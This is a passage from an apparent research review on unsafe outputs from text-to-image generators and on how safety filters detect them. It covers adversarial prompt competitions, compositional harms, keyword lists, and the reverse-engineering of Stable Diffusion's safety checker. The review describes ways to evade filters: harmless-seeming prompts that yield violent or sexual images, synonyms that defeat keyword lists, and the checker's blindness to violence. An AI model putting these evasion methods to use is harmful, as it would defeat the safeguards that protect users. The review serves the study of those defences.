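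An automatic toxicity rating marked only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, but the classifiers flagged 39% of the images. The share of flagged images ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking content. It also varied a lot between prompts. A random set of 25 prompts would be expected to include at least one with 96% of its images flagged.

These prompts are not ordinary, however, because the researchers found them by searching Lexica, a public gallery of generated images, for 26 words and phrases that describe unsafe content. Lexica ranks its images by their CLIP similarity to the search text, so a prompt entered I2P only if Stable Diffusion had already turned it into a picture that CLIP matched with one of those phrases. The 39% is therefore closer to a measure of how often the generator produces an unsafe image from a prompt that has already led to one.

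The toxicity figure comes from Perspective, a tool built to find rude or abusive comments. It could easily pass a polite request for a picture of a nude or of a battlefield full of corpses, so the share of I2P prompts without any explicit term must be lower than 98.5%, perhaps much lower.

The classifiers also flag harmless images. Even with Schramowski and colleagues' own safeguard at its strongest setting, they flagged 9% of the images, most of which the researchers believe were harmless. If the classifiers wrongly flag 9% of harmless images and miss no unsafe ones, the true rate of unsafe images without the safeguard is about 33%. The classifiers look less reliable in another of the researchers' tests, which used toxic sentences from a language-model benchmark as prompts. They flagged 40% of the resulting images, though many showed little more than random letters.

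### Does the unsafe content come from the encoder or the generator?

I2P alone isn't enough to answer this, because it tests one encoder together with one generator. The same paper describes two other relevant experiments. In the first, the researchers generated 100 images for each of 50 countries, using prompts made up of a nationality and the word "body". On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, and Japan had the highest share, at over 75%. In the second, they used CLIP to find the 100 images closest to each prompt in the English part of LAION-5B, which Stable Diffusion was trained on. On average, 22% of these images showed explicit nudity, and Japan again had the highest share, at 90%.

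The generator therefore had many chances to learn the link from its own training data. But CLIP selected the 100 images that were counted, so the encoder's biases affect the second set of figures too. The results for the generators that Wolfe and colleagues tested are ambiguous in the same way.

The second experiment repeated the tests on Stable Diffusion v2.0. Its developers had removed sexual images from the generator's training data, but nobody had removed them from the text encoder's training data.

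| Prompts | Flagged, v1.4 | Flagged, v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality and "body" | 36% | 12% |
| I2P, sexual | 35% | 29% |
| I2P, self-harm | 40% | 40% |
| I2P, shocking | 52% | 51% |
| I2P, violence | 43% | 44% |
| I2P, illegal activity | 34% | 37% |
| I2P, hate | 40% | 44% |
| I2P, harassment | 34% | 40% |

The rate fell clearly only for sexual content, which the developers had filtered out of the generator's training data. Version 2.0 also has a different text encoder, which could also explain the drop. But there is no obvious reason why an encoder trained on unfiltered data would lose its links to nudity and keep its links to violence, so the filtering is the more likely cause.

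The encoder could still link ordinary prompts to nudity, though. A generator trained on almost no nude images will draw nudity badly or not at all, however close to nudity the encoder places a prompt. So the experiment shows that the generator's training data largely determines whether such a link becomes visible in pictures. The remaining 12% might come from a link in the encoder or from nude images that the filter missed.

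### How often do everyday captions lead to flagged images?

*ART* (2024) measured how often ordinary prompts produce unsafe pictures, as a baseline for its other experiments. It picked 255 captions at random from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions written by people, so no caption was chosen for the pictures it would produce. Four text classifiers rated 248 of the captions safe. Stable Diffusion v1.5 then drew five images for each, and six image classifiers checked the results.

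For 16 of the 248 captions (6.45%), at least one classifier flagged at least one of the caption's five images. The six classifiers raised 24 flags in total, so they flagged between 16 and 24 of the 1,240 images, or less than 2%.

Most of these flags are probably false alarms. Half came from Q16. Two classifiers built to detect sexual images raised one flag between them, and Stable Diffusion's safety checker raised four. The checker's flag rate was 0.3%, lower than the 1.1% of real photographs without people that it wrongly flagged in Leu and colleagues' audit. *ART* also attributes the flags mainly to sensitive classifiers.

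The baseline rate of less than 2% may be a little too low, because the generator also received a standard list of things to avoid. Users add such lists to get better-looking pictures, but this one included horror and disfigurement. MSCOCO captions are also plainer than what many people type into an image generator. Still, the rate for I2P was 39%, so the choice of prompts must matter far more than these details. This generator seems to produce unsafe pictures only rarely when given plain descriptions of everyday scenes.

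### Harmless prompts written to cause trouble

*Adversarial Nibbler* used a public competition in 2023 to collect prompts that people deliberately kept harmless while hoping for an unsafe picture. These prompts fall between the everyday captions and I2P. Participants typed a prompt and saw up to 12 images from five generators (DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion), in random order and without the generators' names. They could submit any harmful image with its prompt and answer questions about what was wrong with it. Five professional raters then judged the text and image of each submission, and the participant earned 0.2 points for every rater who considered the prompt safe and the image unsafe.

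The competition received about 1,500 prompt-image pairs from 88 people. At least three of the five raters considered the text safe in 789 of these pairs, and they judged about 60% of the images in those pairs unsafe. When they did not consider the text safe, they judged about 82% of the images unsafe.

The 60% measures how often the raters agreed, not the chance that a harmless prompt produces an unsafe picture. Every pair was included because a participant had already found the image harmful. The raters mostly agreed about sexual images, which participants reported in 821 pairs and at least three raters saw in 769. For stereotypes the numbers were 407 and 3, so much of the disagreement was probably about what counts as a stereotype.

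The number of attempts gives a better idea of how common such failures are. Participants tried around 12,000 different prompts and submitted about 1,240 of them, or one in ten, even though they were looking for failures and could choose from up to 12 images each time. This is only a rough guide, because they may not have submitted every harmful image they saw, and one person made more than half of the attempts.

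Participants marked the cause of the generator's failure as unclear for half of the submissions. Those cases would be the most interesting for studying learned associations, but the competition's results don't show whether the encoder or the generator was responsible. All five systems use text encoders from the CLIP family, and the organisers chose not to publish results for each system, partly to avoid advertising weaknesses. Even separate results would not have isolated the cause, because the systems differ in both their encoders and their training sets.

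### When a harmless scene looks violent

Some of the submissions need no learned link. The competition's own example is the prompt "sleeping horse in ketchup", and the resulting picture would look like a dead horse in blood. An encoder can correctly place this prompt near farm animals and food, and a generator can correctly draw a horse lying still in a thick red liquid. But a picture can't easily show that the horse is asleep or that the liquid is ketchup, so people who see only the picture will probably think of violence.

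This is resemblance, as with the tomato sauce on a white shirt. The unsafe meaning appears only in the picture, so even a good analysis of the text embedding would find no violence in it, though it might detect a learned association.

In practice the two can mix. If most training pictures of animals lying in red liquid show dead animals, the generator may add wounds that the prompt didn't mention. Replacing the ketchup with mustard would help to identify the cause. If the horse still looks injured, the generator has learned to link animals lying in liquid with injury, but if it looks violent only in ketchup, the colour is the cause.

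Participants attributed 210 submissions to visual similarity of this kind, and at least three raters chose the same explanation for 87. Resemblance is therefore a real but minor part of the collection. "Ketchup" was also the word most strongly tied to violent images, but this says little about how people normally write prompts, since the submission form itself used ketchup as its example. (Participants also had an option for harmless concepts that become unsafe in combination, which is a separate problem.)

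### Generators that read prompts with a language model

Some newer generators use a multimodal language model, which handles both text and images, to interpret the prompt and produce the picture. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them with two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version. Each model generated ten images for each of 1,184 prompts, with all external safety filters switched off.

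Most of these prompts are far from ordinary. They include 500 toxic posts from the forum 4chan and 60 prompts written around explicitly unsafe phrases. The 220 prompts from I2P come closest to everyday language, but they were chosen because they had already led to flagged images.

The main classifier was OpenAI's moderation service, which agreed with human labels on 89.2% of a sample of 400 images. On the 30 longest and most detailed explicit prompts, it flagged 28% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 20% from Turbo. For the five newer models, the rate ranged from 30% to 61%. The researchers also published results from a second classifier, which agreed with people only 73.5% of the time:

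| Generator | I2P prompts | 4chan posts | Detailed explicit prompts | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 10.7% | 1.2% | 38.3% | 80.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 4.7% | 7.6% | 33.7% | 66.0% |
| Bagel | 21.7% | 10.6% | 61.3% | 4.5% |
| Janus | 14.3% | 10.7% | 31.3% | 4.5% |
| Janus Pro | 14.4% | 14.1% | 65.7% | 0% |
| TokenFlow | 8.2% | 8.0% | 39.7% | 0% |
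| VILA-U | 20.2% | 38.7% | 44.3% | 0% |

The newer models again had higher rates on average. But Janus had fewer flagged images than either diffusion model on the detailed prompts, and TokenFlow had fewer than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on I2P.

Leng and colleagues attribute the gap to how well the models interpret their prompts. The diffusion models often responded to the forum posts with black patches, meaningless shapes or pictures of garbled text. The last column of the table gives the share of these damaged images for 50 of the posts. The moderation service passed 99.4% of the damaged images as safe, so a model that produces them gets a good safety score. To check whether the offensive words caused the damage, the researchers rewrote the 50 posts with harmless words. The diffusion models still produced damaged images 75.5% and 66.5% of the time.

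We can roughly correct for this by assuming that damaged images are never flagged and that the damage rates for the 50 posts apply to all 500. Only 34% of Turbo's images would then be intact. Since 7.6% of all its images were flagged, that would be about 22% of the intact ones, a higher rate than for any of the newer models except VILA-U. The corrected rate for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is 6%, still the lowest. The correction is probably too large, since the researchers picked the 50 posts for their complex language.

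Image damage is a convincing explanation for the results on the forum posts, which weren't written to describe pictures. The researchers didn't report damage rates for the other prompts, except in a test where they translated the detailed prompts into Chinese. In that test, both diffusion models scored zero because their images were damaged or unrelated to the prompt, while Janus, Janus Pro and VILA-U averaged between 18% and 24%.

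Leng and colleagues also considered whether the newer models add unsafe details to prompts. When they asked three of these models to rephrase the detailed prompts, the average toxicity score fell from 0.37 to between 0.12 and 0.25. This counts against the idea, although a model that rephrases prompts in less toxic language might still add unsafe details when it generates an image.

The comparison can't separate the effect of the text encoder from that of the generator's training, because the newer models differ from Stable Diffusion 3.5 in their text encoders, image generation methods and training data. Stable Diffusion 3.5 also combines two CLIP text encoders with T5, so its results don't isolate the effect of CLIP. All seven are openly available models from 2024 and 2025, and commercial generators may behave differently.

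The most useful data on ordinary prompts may be the 3,500 images that the researchers generated from harmless rewrites of the 50 posts. They did not analyse these images for safety, and the paper reports only how many were damaged. Running the same classifiers on them, and having people check the flagged ones, would show whether better understanding of prompts makes a generator riskier in general or only more likely to follow prompts that ask for something unsafe. If better understanding is the whole explanation, the newer models should produce very few unsafe images from the harmless rewrites.

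## Can harmless concepts combine into an unsafe one that the space does not register?

A similarity score can detect association and resemblance because they put a harmless word or picture unusually close to unsafe content. Composition may not have this effect. If a picture is unsafe only because of what two harmless things mean together, an encoder that represents only those two things will place the picture among harmless ones.

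Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TwoHamsters*, give a formal definition. Let F(x) be true if content x is acceptable under a given safety policy, and let v¹ ⊕ v² stand for a picture in which two concepts appear and interact. The pair is compositionally unsafe if

$$F(v^1)\;\wedge\;F(v^2)\;\wedge\;\neg F(v^1\oplus v^2)$$

The study pairs concepts that are acceptable alone but not when shown together, such as a syringe and white powder. A syringe could belong to a nurse and white powder could be flour, but a picture of both suggests drug injection.

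Whether a pair meets the definition depends on the policy and on the viewer, since the definition requires only that some groups perceive the harm. About a fifth of the prompts are in the hate category, where most pairs rely on stereotypes that a viewer from another culture may not know.

### How the benchmark works

The benchmark's name refers to hamsters, which live alone and fight when kept together. Language models generated pairs while imitating people from different cultures, and a committee of experts chose 51 of them. The prompts came from existing collections and from a language model, and a blocklist kept out explicit terms.

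This gave over 100,000 candidates. The researchers removed near-duplicates and any prompt whose test image, according to CLIP, did not clearly show both concepts. Two reviewers then checked each remaining sample and removed about 5% more. The first version, from April 2026, has 17,500 prompts and covers 10 generators. A revised version has about 20,000 prompts and covers 13 generators.

An automatic evaluator judges the generated images. It counts an image as a violation if it shows both concepts and is unsafe, and the defence rate is the share of images that are not violations. If a is the share of images showing both concepts, and d is the share of those that are safe, then

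$$\text{defence rate} = 1 - a(1-d)$$

A generator can therefore get a high defence rate by drawing badly, because a picture that leaves out the powder counts as defended. The revised version separates such failures from images that show both concepts. FLUX.1, a recent open generator, drew the requested combination in 99.35% of cases and had a defence rate of 1.57%. Among the images that showed both concepts, the defence rate was 0.93%. These figures agree with the formula, since 0.65% of all images lacked a concept and another 0.92% showed both but passed as safe.

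The first version does not give this breakdown, but it reports how often each generator drew a single concept correctly. The last column below is a rough estimate of what the defence rate would be if every picture with both concepts were unsafe and the generator missed each concept independently.

| Generator | Single concept drawn | Defence rate | Expected from missing concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
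| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 89.2% | 40.9% | 20.4% |
| SDXL | 95.9% | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| Janus-Pro | 90.9% | 19.0% | 17.4% |
| Stable Diffusion v3.5 | 98.1% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Missing concepts can explain nearly all the apparent safety of the last three generators. The two older ones do better than this estimate predicts, but they may also be more likely to leave out an object when a prompt asks for two. Zhang, Liang and colleagues conclude that generators become more vulnerable as they follow instructions better. A more accurate conclusion would be that none of these generators shows much sign of avoiding the combinations, and that the older ones often fail to draw them.

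The result for FLUX.1 is also partly due to selection, because test images generated by FLUX.1 were used to choose which prompts stayed in the benchmark. A prompt that FLUX.1 could not depict was unlikely to be included.

The evaluator consists of a frozen CLIP image encoder with three small classifiers, one for each of the two concepts and one for the safety category. The concept classifiers were right over 98% of the time and the safety classifier only about 80%, so the evaluator gives priority to the concepts. If both are clearly visible, it looks the pair up in the benchmark's list. This gives the evaluator its own bias, since a harmless image of a pharmacist preparing an injection from a powdered antibiotic would probably count as unsafe.

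The evaluator's scores correlated with human risk ratings at 0.83 on 500 images from the benchmark and at 0.49 on 500 images of pairs it had never seen. The 99.35% figure is therefore good evidence that FLUX.1 draws the pairs it is asked for, but weaker evidence of how many of those images people would find harmful.

### Where do the combined images lie?

Zhang, Liang and colleagues embedded the images with CLIP ViT-L/14 and plotted them in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method for visualizing high-dimensional data. Images combining two concepts consistently appeared between the clusters for the separate concepts. The researchers also compared each image with its own prompt and with texts naming explicitly harmful categories, and found clearly higher cosine similarities with the prompts.

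Park and colleagues found that explicit unsafe terms are separable from harmless ones. In this example, however, the words map to a place between syringes and powder, and the picture there is already unsafe. This counts against the view that every unsafe meaning has its own region of the space, which ordinary words may or may not reach. A filter that measures closeness to explicit drug abuse could miss the picture.

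The t-SNE map is weak evidence, though. T-SNE mainly preserves which points are neighbours, so images that resemble two clusters tend to appear between them even if they also differ from both in some third direction. The prompts were also selected so that CLIP recognised both harmless concepts in the test image, which partly guaranteed that the image would be close to them.

The comparison with harmful texts has a similar problem. An image usually matches a detailed description of what it shows better than the name of a broad category, and this may be as true of openly violent pictures. The researchers also used only a limited set of harmful texts. A picture of a syringe and powder might match "a person injecting drugs" well even if it matches "illegal activity" poorly.

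A better test would compare the combined images with images of each part alone. In an invented example, the text "drug abuse" has a cosine of 0.16 with pictures of syringes, 0.14 with pictures of white powder and 0.20 with pictures of both. The combined pictures have a cosine of 0.32 with their own prompts, so the prompts fit them far better than "drug abuse" does, as the study found. Yet at CLIP's temperature, the rise from 0.16 to 0.20 multiplies the weight of "drug abuse" by e⁴, or about 55. The encoder would have registered the combination, but the published comparison would not show it.

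The embedding space probably registers some pairs better than others. If web captions often describe pictures of syringes and powder as drug use, the encoder should have learned to associate that combination with drug use. When captions seldom explain what a pair means together, the encoder gets no similar training signal beyond the separate concepts. Comparing the results for each pair with how often captions name the harm would test this.

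The researchers also examined FLUX.1's attention maps, which show the parts of an image that the generator links to a given word. The maps highlighted the right areas for words that name visible things, but for harmful keywords they did not highlight the two objects together. The researchers infer that FLUX.1 does not understand the combination. They may be right, but an abstract word has no obvious location in a picture, and the published examples include no openly harmful images for comparison.

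### Why one boundary cannot cover many pairs

Even if an encoder records only the parts and not the concept they form together, such as drug abuse, a classifier can still detect a single known pair. It could give one point for a syringe and one for white powder, then flag any picture with more than 1.5 points.

This stops working once there are several pairs. Suppose that the embedding of a combined picture is simply the sum of its parts' embeddings, ignoring the rescaling to length one. A linear classifier then adds a score f for each part and compares the total with a threshold t. Let A and B be another unsafe pair, and suppose that a syringe with B is harmless, as is A with powder. To catch both unsafe pairs, the classifier needs

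$$f(\text{syringe})+f(\text{powder})>t,\qquad f(A)+f(B)>t$$

and to pass both harmless ones it needs

$$f(\text{syringe})+f(B)\le t,\qquad f(A)+f(\text{powder})\le t$$

Adding the first two conditions shows that the four scores must sum to more than 2t, but adding the other two shows that the same sum must be at most 2t. No set of scores can satisfy both, so neither a single flat boundary nor a threshold on similarity to one harmful direction can classify all four pictures correctly.

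A separate rule for each pair avoids the contradiction, but someone has to list the pairs, and 10,000 concepts form about 50 million. Real embeddings are not exact sums, so a real encoder may do better than this argument suggests, but only if it encodes something about the combination beyond its parts.

In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. They built 600 groups of four cases. Each group pairs each of two photographs, one of a safe scene and one of a hazardous scene, with each of two written requests, one to describe the scene and one to act in it. Only the request to act in the hazardous scene is unsafe. A rule that uses only the image or only the request can rank the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups.

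Linear classifiers trained on the models' intermediate states ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% and 93.0% of groups. But classifiers given separately encoded image and text states, placed side by side, still did so in 93.0% and 85.9%. They needed no interaction between the two inputs, because adding one point for a hazardous scene and one for a request to act is enough to rank the unsafe case first.

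Unsafe combinations can therefore be detected from their embeddings even if they have no region of their own. However, the test suits an additive rule because every group combines a hazard with an action, and the 51 pairs share no such pattern. In a separate test, the researchers trained classifiers on one public safety benchmark and applied them to another, and the probability that an unsafe case scored higher than a safe one was only 0.48 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance.

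### Tests of filters and concept removal

Zhang, Liang and colleagues also ran seven existing filters on a fifth of the benchmark. Stable Diffusion's safety checker caught none of the unsafe images, including those in the sexual category. LAION's CLIP-based detector caught 0.68%. LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model trained for safety decisions, caught 41.06%, and Q16 caught 52.69%. Studies that use classifiers like these to measure how often generators produce unsafe images will therefore mostly miss compositional harm.

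The best result, 81.52%, came from a filter that reads only the prompt. This is odd because the prompts should contain nothing explicit. The language model that wrote many of them was told to bring out the risk through how the concepts interact, so some of the wording may hint at harm. The filter may also flag a lot of harmless text. Readers cannot tell which explanation is right because the study reports no false alarm rates.

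*Safe Semantics, Unsafe Interpretations* (2025) combines harmless images with harmless questions. It has a language model answer each question without the image and discards any question that turns out to be unsafe in text alone.

The evaluator, trained on the benchmark's own pairs, caught 99.49% of the test images. Zhang, Liang and colleagues infer that the other filters lack suitable training data rather than capacity. This is convincing for the 51 listed pairs, and the result shows that frozen CLIP features contain enough information to recognise both parts of a pair. The test provides little evidence about unlisted pairs, and the researchers do not present the evaluator as a general filter. They point out that a harmless combination can become offensive as a culture changes.

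Nine methods for suppressing concepts in SDXL had mixed results on the four pairs with the most prompts. Without any of them, the defence rates were between 0.41% and 32.43%. One method, UCE, raised the rate for one pair from 11% to 66%, but changed the other three only slightly, lowering two. COGFD, which targets combinations, raised the rate for another pair from 0.41% to 74.18%, but gained less than ten percentage points on the others. Only KSCU substantially raised the rate for all four pairs, by 16 to 28 points.

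The researchers describe the damage to harmless concepts as catastrophic, but their figures do not generally support this. With KSCU, the generator's success rate at drawing the individual concepts fell by between 2 and 9 points. In the one case where COGFD worked well, that rate fell from 99.18% to 95.70%. That result suggests that a generator can lose the ability to draw a combination and still draw its parts, although no method achieved this reliably.

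### Sets of harmless images

In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the parts appear in separate pictures, as they might in a social media post. A language model wrote unsafe scenarios in seven categories and divided each scenario into several harmless scenes, which image generators drew. The researchers added image sets from two existing benchmarks. They kept a label if three commercial models agreed on it, and asked human annotators about the rest. This gave 1,434 unsafe sets, which they matched with an equal number of safe ones.

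The proposed safeguard, MiShield, is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on 2,294 of these sets. Before giving a verdict, it writes three sentences that name the relevant items in the images, describe how they relate and state what they together imply. A more capable model supplied the analyses MiShield was trained on.

The test had 287 unsafe and 287 safe sets of images. Commercial moderation services usually accept one image at a time, so the researchers also merged each set into a single picture.

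| System | Unsafe caught, merged | Safe flagged, merged | Unsafe caught, separate | Safe flagged, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 16.4% | 3.5% | – | – |
| Alibaba moderation | 10.5% | 4.9% | – | – |
| Tencent moderation | 30.0% | 16.7% | – | – |
| Llama Guard 4 | 9.4% | 1.4% | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.4% | 1.0% | 45.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.5% | 10.1% | 75.6% | 6.3% |
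| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.1% | 9.1% | 94.1% | 32.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.4% | 9.8% | 86.1% | 18.8% |
| MiShield | 70.0% | 3.1% | 92.0% | 9.8% |

On merged images, OpenAI's moderation model caught 16.38% of the unsafe sets, while Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 71.43%, the highest recall of any model. MiShield missed only four more sets than Gemini and raised about a third as many false alarms. Merging makes the task harder, since MiShield caught 92% when it received the images separately. But the large general models received the same merged images as the moderation services and caught roughly two to seven times as many unsafe sets, so the format cannot be the main reason for the services' low recall.

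### What does reasoning over the whole add?

If a filter scores each picture against a harmful text and averages the scores, the average cannot exceed the highest score, so a set of pictures that each pass will also pass as a set. The same is true if the filter takes the highest score instead of the average. A model that processes the pictures together can base its answer on a relation between them, for example that the powder in one might go into the syringe in another. It can also weigh this against an innocent explanation, such as a pharmacy in the background.

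However, a language model alone is not enough. Llama Guard 4, which was trained specifically for safety, caught fewer than one in ten unsafe sets. Qwen3-VL-8B caught 45% of the separate sets before Lv and colleagues trained it and 92% afterwards. The trained model, MiShield, was right 86.7% of the time on categories left out of its training, compared with 63.5% for the original model, so it did more than memorize the harms it was trained on.

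The contribution of the written reasoning is less clear. Leaving out the sentence that names the relevant things lowered accuracy from 91.1% to 88.0%, or by about 18 of the 574 sets. Leaving out any other part lowered it by two to six sets, which could be chance. The researchers did not train a version on the labels alone, so the new examples may account for most of the improvement.

Reasoning also introduces mistakes. MiShield misinterpreted a meat market followed by anatomical models as a trade in human remains, and a set about drug dealing as sweets ready for packing. Even Gemini missed 82 of the 287 unsafe sets in the merged test.

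False alarms would matter more in practice than in a test where half the sets are unsafe. If one set in a thousand were unsafe, MiShield, at its rates on merged images, would correctly flag about 700 sets per million and wrongly flag about 31,000.

The test may also make the task look easier than it is. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues found that in five public safety benchmarks, a classifier could predict the labels from the images without the requests. Something similar could happen here if single pictures from the unsafe sets look more suspicious than those from the safe sets. The researchers could check by rearranging the pictures from unsafe sets into harmless sets, so that no single picture predicts the label. The labels may also favour Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Claude, because these models helped produce them.

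Neither study compares reasoning with similarity scores on the same sets, and the moderation services may not use CLIP-style embeddings. A direct comparison would test a CLIP similarity filter and a vision-language model on the rearranged sets, with both set to the same false-alarm rate.

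## What do keyword filters and embedding filters catch and miss?

A keyword filter blocks a prompt if it contains any word on a list. It needs no neural network and almost no compute. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) report in *Latent Guard* that the image generators Midjourney and Leonardo.ai appear to use such lists, and that DALL-E 3 combines a list with a language model and an image classifier. An embedding filter compares positions in the embedding space instead of spellings, so it may recognise an unsafe word that is missing from the list.

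### What a short word list catches

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, tested how well a short keyword list catches unsafe prompts. They derived 14 risk categories from the usage policies of seven image platforms and technology companies, and collected 6,432 prompts that had led Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX to generate the intended unsafe content. They used GPT-4o to pick out the key words of each prompt, then listed the most frequent ones in each category. For political figures, logos and cartoon characters, they listed every name that occurred in the prompts.

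| Category | Entries in the list | Prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 21 | 97.9% |
| Borderline pornography | 20 | 98.5% |
| Weapons and conflict | 20 | 89.4% |
| Blood | 20 | 98.2% |
| Drug crime | 20 | 99.4% |
| Illegal trade | 20 | 97.7% |
| Theft and robbery | 20 | 92.4% |
| Other illegal acts | 34 | 69.2% |
| Terrifying content | 20 | 89.2% |
| Other disturbing content | 20 | 79.4% |
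| Political metaphor | 27 | 90.3% |
| Political figures | 202 | 99.8% |
| Logos | 440 | 100% |
| Cartoon characters | 198 | 100% |

For blood and for drug crime, a single word was enough to find about 90% of the prompts. "Other illegal acts" is the hardest category because it ranges from poaching to forgery and hacking, which share little vocabulary.

These are best-case figures, because the researchers tested the list on the same prompts they had built it from. A language model had also rewritten those prompts to emphasise the category. A model told to emphasise blood will probably use the word "blood", while a real user may not.

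The study's figures also conflict with each other. Putting a keyword filter in front of Stable Diffusion v1.4 cut the share of prompts that led to at least one unsafe image in two attempts from 79.0% to 11.9%. A blocked prompt produces no image, so the share that still leads to unsafe images can't be larger than the share the list misses, but the reported figure is larger in nine of the 14 categories. For political figures, the list supposedly misses only 0.2% of prompts, but 17.8% still led to unsafe images. The two experiments must have used different lists, prompts or matching rules.

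In a more independent test by Liu and colleagues, a language model wrote unsafe prompts around 145 harmful concepts, then a harmless version of each with the concept removed. A keyword filter that listed the 145 concepts classified 89.5% of the prompts correctly. When the language model replaced the concepts in the unsafe prompts with synonyms, accuracy fell to 48.2%. Half the prompts in each test were harmless, so random guessing would have given 50%.

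### What happens when ordinary words go on the list?

The study doesn't report how many of the harmless prompts the list blocked, but its two accuracy figures set limits. Let t be the share of unsafe prompts that the list blocks and f the share of harmless ones. With equal numbers of both,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{t + (1-f)}{2}$$

The list blocked between 3.6% and 21% of the harmless prompts, which were the same in both tests. These bounds come from the accuracy scores, where t is the share of unsafe prompts blocked and f is the share of harmless prompts blocked. An accuracy of 0.895 means that t − f = 0.79, and since t can't exceed 1, f is at most 0.21. In the synonym test, t − f = −0.036, and since t can't be negative, f is at least 0.036. Everyday prompts would probably cause fewer false alarms, because the harmless prompts in these tests were close copies of unsafe ones.

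Keyword filters raise false alarms when they block ordinary words, as the list in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* does. Its entries for illegal trade include "cash", "money", "bag", "seller" and "exchange", which are typical of the scenes in the prompts but don't name anything illegal. The list catches 97.7% of those prompts by blocking such words, but it would also block a picture of a market stall. The entries for drug crime include "pill", "needle" and "syringe", which would stop a clinic from illustrating a vaccination leaflet. The entry "breast" would block pictures for a cancer screening campaign.

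We can estimate how often the list blocks harmless prompts by comparing its published entries with the harmless terms in Park and colleagues' study. If we count only whole words, the entries match 14 of the 150 safety-adjacent terms, including "wound care", "ceremonial sword" and "stage combat", but only one of the 180 general terms, "bag". The chance of a match is higher for a whole prompt because it contains many words. If harmless prompts each mentioned ten things, and each thing had a 1 in 180 chance of being on the list, the list would block about 5% of them.

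A moderator who knows that an ordinary word leads to pornography might want to block that word too. For terms of nationality and ethnicity, Birhane and colleagues' caption counts give a rough idea of how much harmless text this would block. Blocking "Latina" would also block the 72% of captions with that word that didn't match the auditors' list of mostly sexual strings. For "desi" the share is 66%. These are captions rather than prompts, and the string matches were unreliable, so the true share of harmless prompts blocked could be higher or lower.

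In the audit, some everyday words for mothers, aunts and grandmothers returned pornography. Blocking those words would stop people from searching for pictures of their own relatives, although the fault lies with the encoder or the index. A keyword filter can't distinguish these searches from searches for pornography, because the word is the only information it has.

### How Stable Diffusion checks its images

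An embedding filter can act on the finished picture instead of the prompt. Stable Diffusion's original safety checker does this, but its developers published only the code and a set of vectors, without saying what the vectors stood for. Rando and colleagues worked out the procedure from the code:

1. The generator draws an image.
2. CLIP's image encoder (ViT-L/14) turns it into an embedding of 768 numbers.
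3. The checker compares this embedding with three "special care" vectors, which are text embeddings of phrases for young children. If the image is close enough to any of them, the checker lowers all the thresholds in the next step by 0.01.
4. It compares the image with 17 other fixed text embeddings, each with its own threshold between 0.18 and 0.22.
5. If any of these 17 similarities exceeds its threshold, the user receives a black image.

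If v is the image embedding, c_i the i-th fixed vector and t_i its threshold, the checker blocks the image if, for at least one i,

$$\cos(v,c_i) > t_i - a$$

where a is 0.01 for images that resemble a child and 0 for all others. An image with a cosine of 0.185 to a concept whose threshold is 0.19 would normally pass. If it also resembled a child, the threshold would drop to 0.18 and the checker would block it. The stricter rule makes sense given how serious a miss would be, but it also means that an innocent family photograph at the beach is more likely to trigger the checker than a similar picture of adults.

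The thresholds have to be low because the modality gap keeps all cosine similarities between images and texts low. A threshold of 0.19 corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees.

Rando and colleagues compared the 17 vectors with the embeddings of a large collection of words to find out what the vectors meant. They identified 15 exactly and came close on the other two, and a list they later found in one of LAION's repositories confirmed the results. All 17 concepts are sexual. The checker has no vector for violence, so in the researchers' tests it let through pictures of people being killed. The developers said they had hidden the concepts to spare users from explicit language, but hiding them also kept anyone who built an application on Stable Diffusion from knowing that they needed another filter for violence.

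The checker misses a lot even for sexual content. *Disciplined Diffusion* tested it on four sets of prompts for sexual images, some written to evade filters. The checker reduced the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected by only 71% to 75%.

The share of harmless pictures that this checker blocks is less clear. *Disciplined Diffusion* cites earlier work claiming that filters like this one can flag up to 99% of harmless images. That rate can't be typical of this checker, which flagged 1.1% of the photographs without people in Leu and colleagues' audit. A rate near 99% would require a very unusual set of pictures.

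Other image classifiers miss different kinds of unsafe content. On the pictures in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, LAION's CLIP-based detector recognised 97.8% of the explicit pornography but only 2.2% of the bloody images, while Q16 recognised 10.5% of the pornography and 88.5% of the bloody images. When these classifiers were used as filters for Stable Diffusion v1.4, 66.2% of prompts still led to an unsafe image with LAION's detector and 51.0% with Q16, compared with 11.9% for the keyword filter. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that unsafe prompts are generally easier to detect than unsafe images. Their results support this only for prompts that state the danger clearly, because a language model had rewritten the prompts to do so.

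### How Latent Guard compares a prompt with a list of concepts

Checking the prompt avoids generating an image that the filter would then block. The simplest method is to embed the prompt and each forbidden concept with CLIP and block the prompt if any cosine similarity is too high. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this method was correct only 62.8% of the time for the concepts later used to train their own filter, even though the prompts named those concepts. A sentence's single embedding also reflects its harmless words. "A man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed" share most of their words, so their embeddings may be close together even though only one is violent.

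Liu and colleagues' filter, Latent Guard, adds a small network that looks for each concept separately:

1. The operator chooses a list of forbidden concepts, and the network computes and stores an embedding for each one.
2. The generator's text encoder turns the user's prompt into a series of vectors, one per token.
3. For each concept, the network gives every token a weight according to its relevance to that concept, and combines the tokens into one embedding using these weights.
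4. The filter calculates the cosine similarity between this embedding and the stored embedding of the concept.
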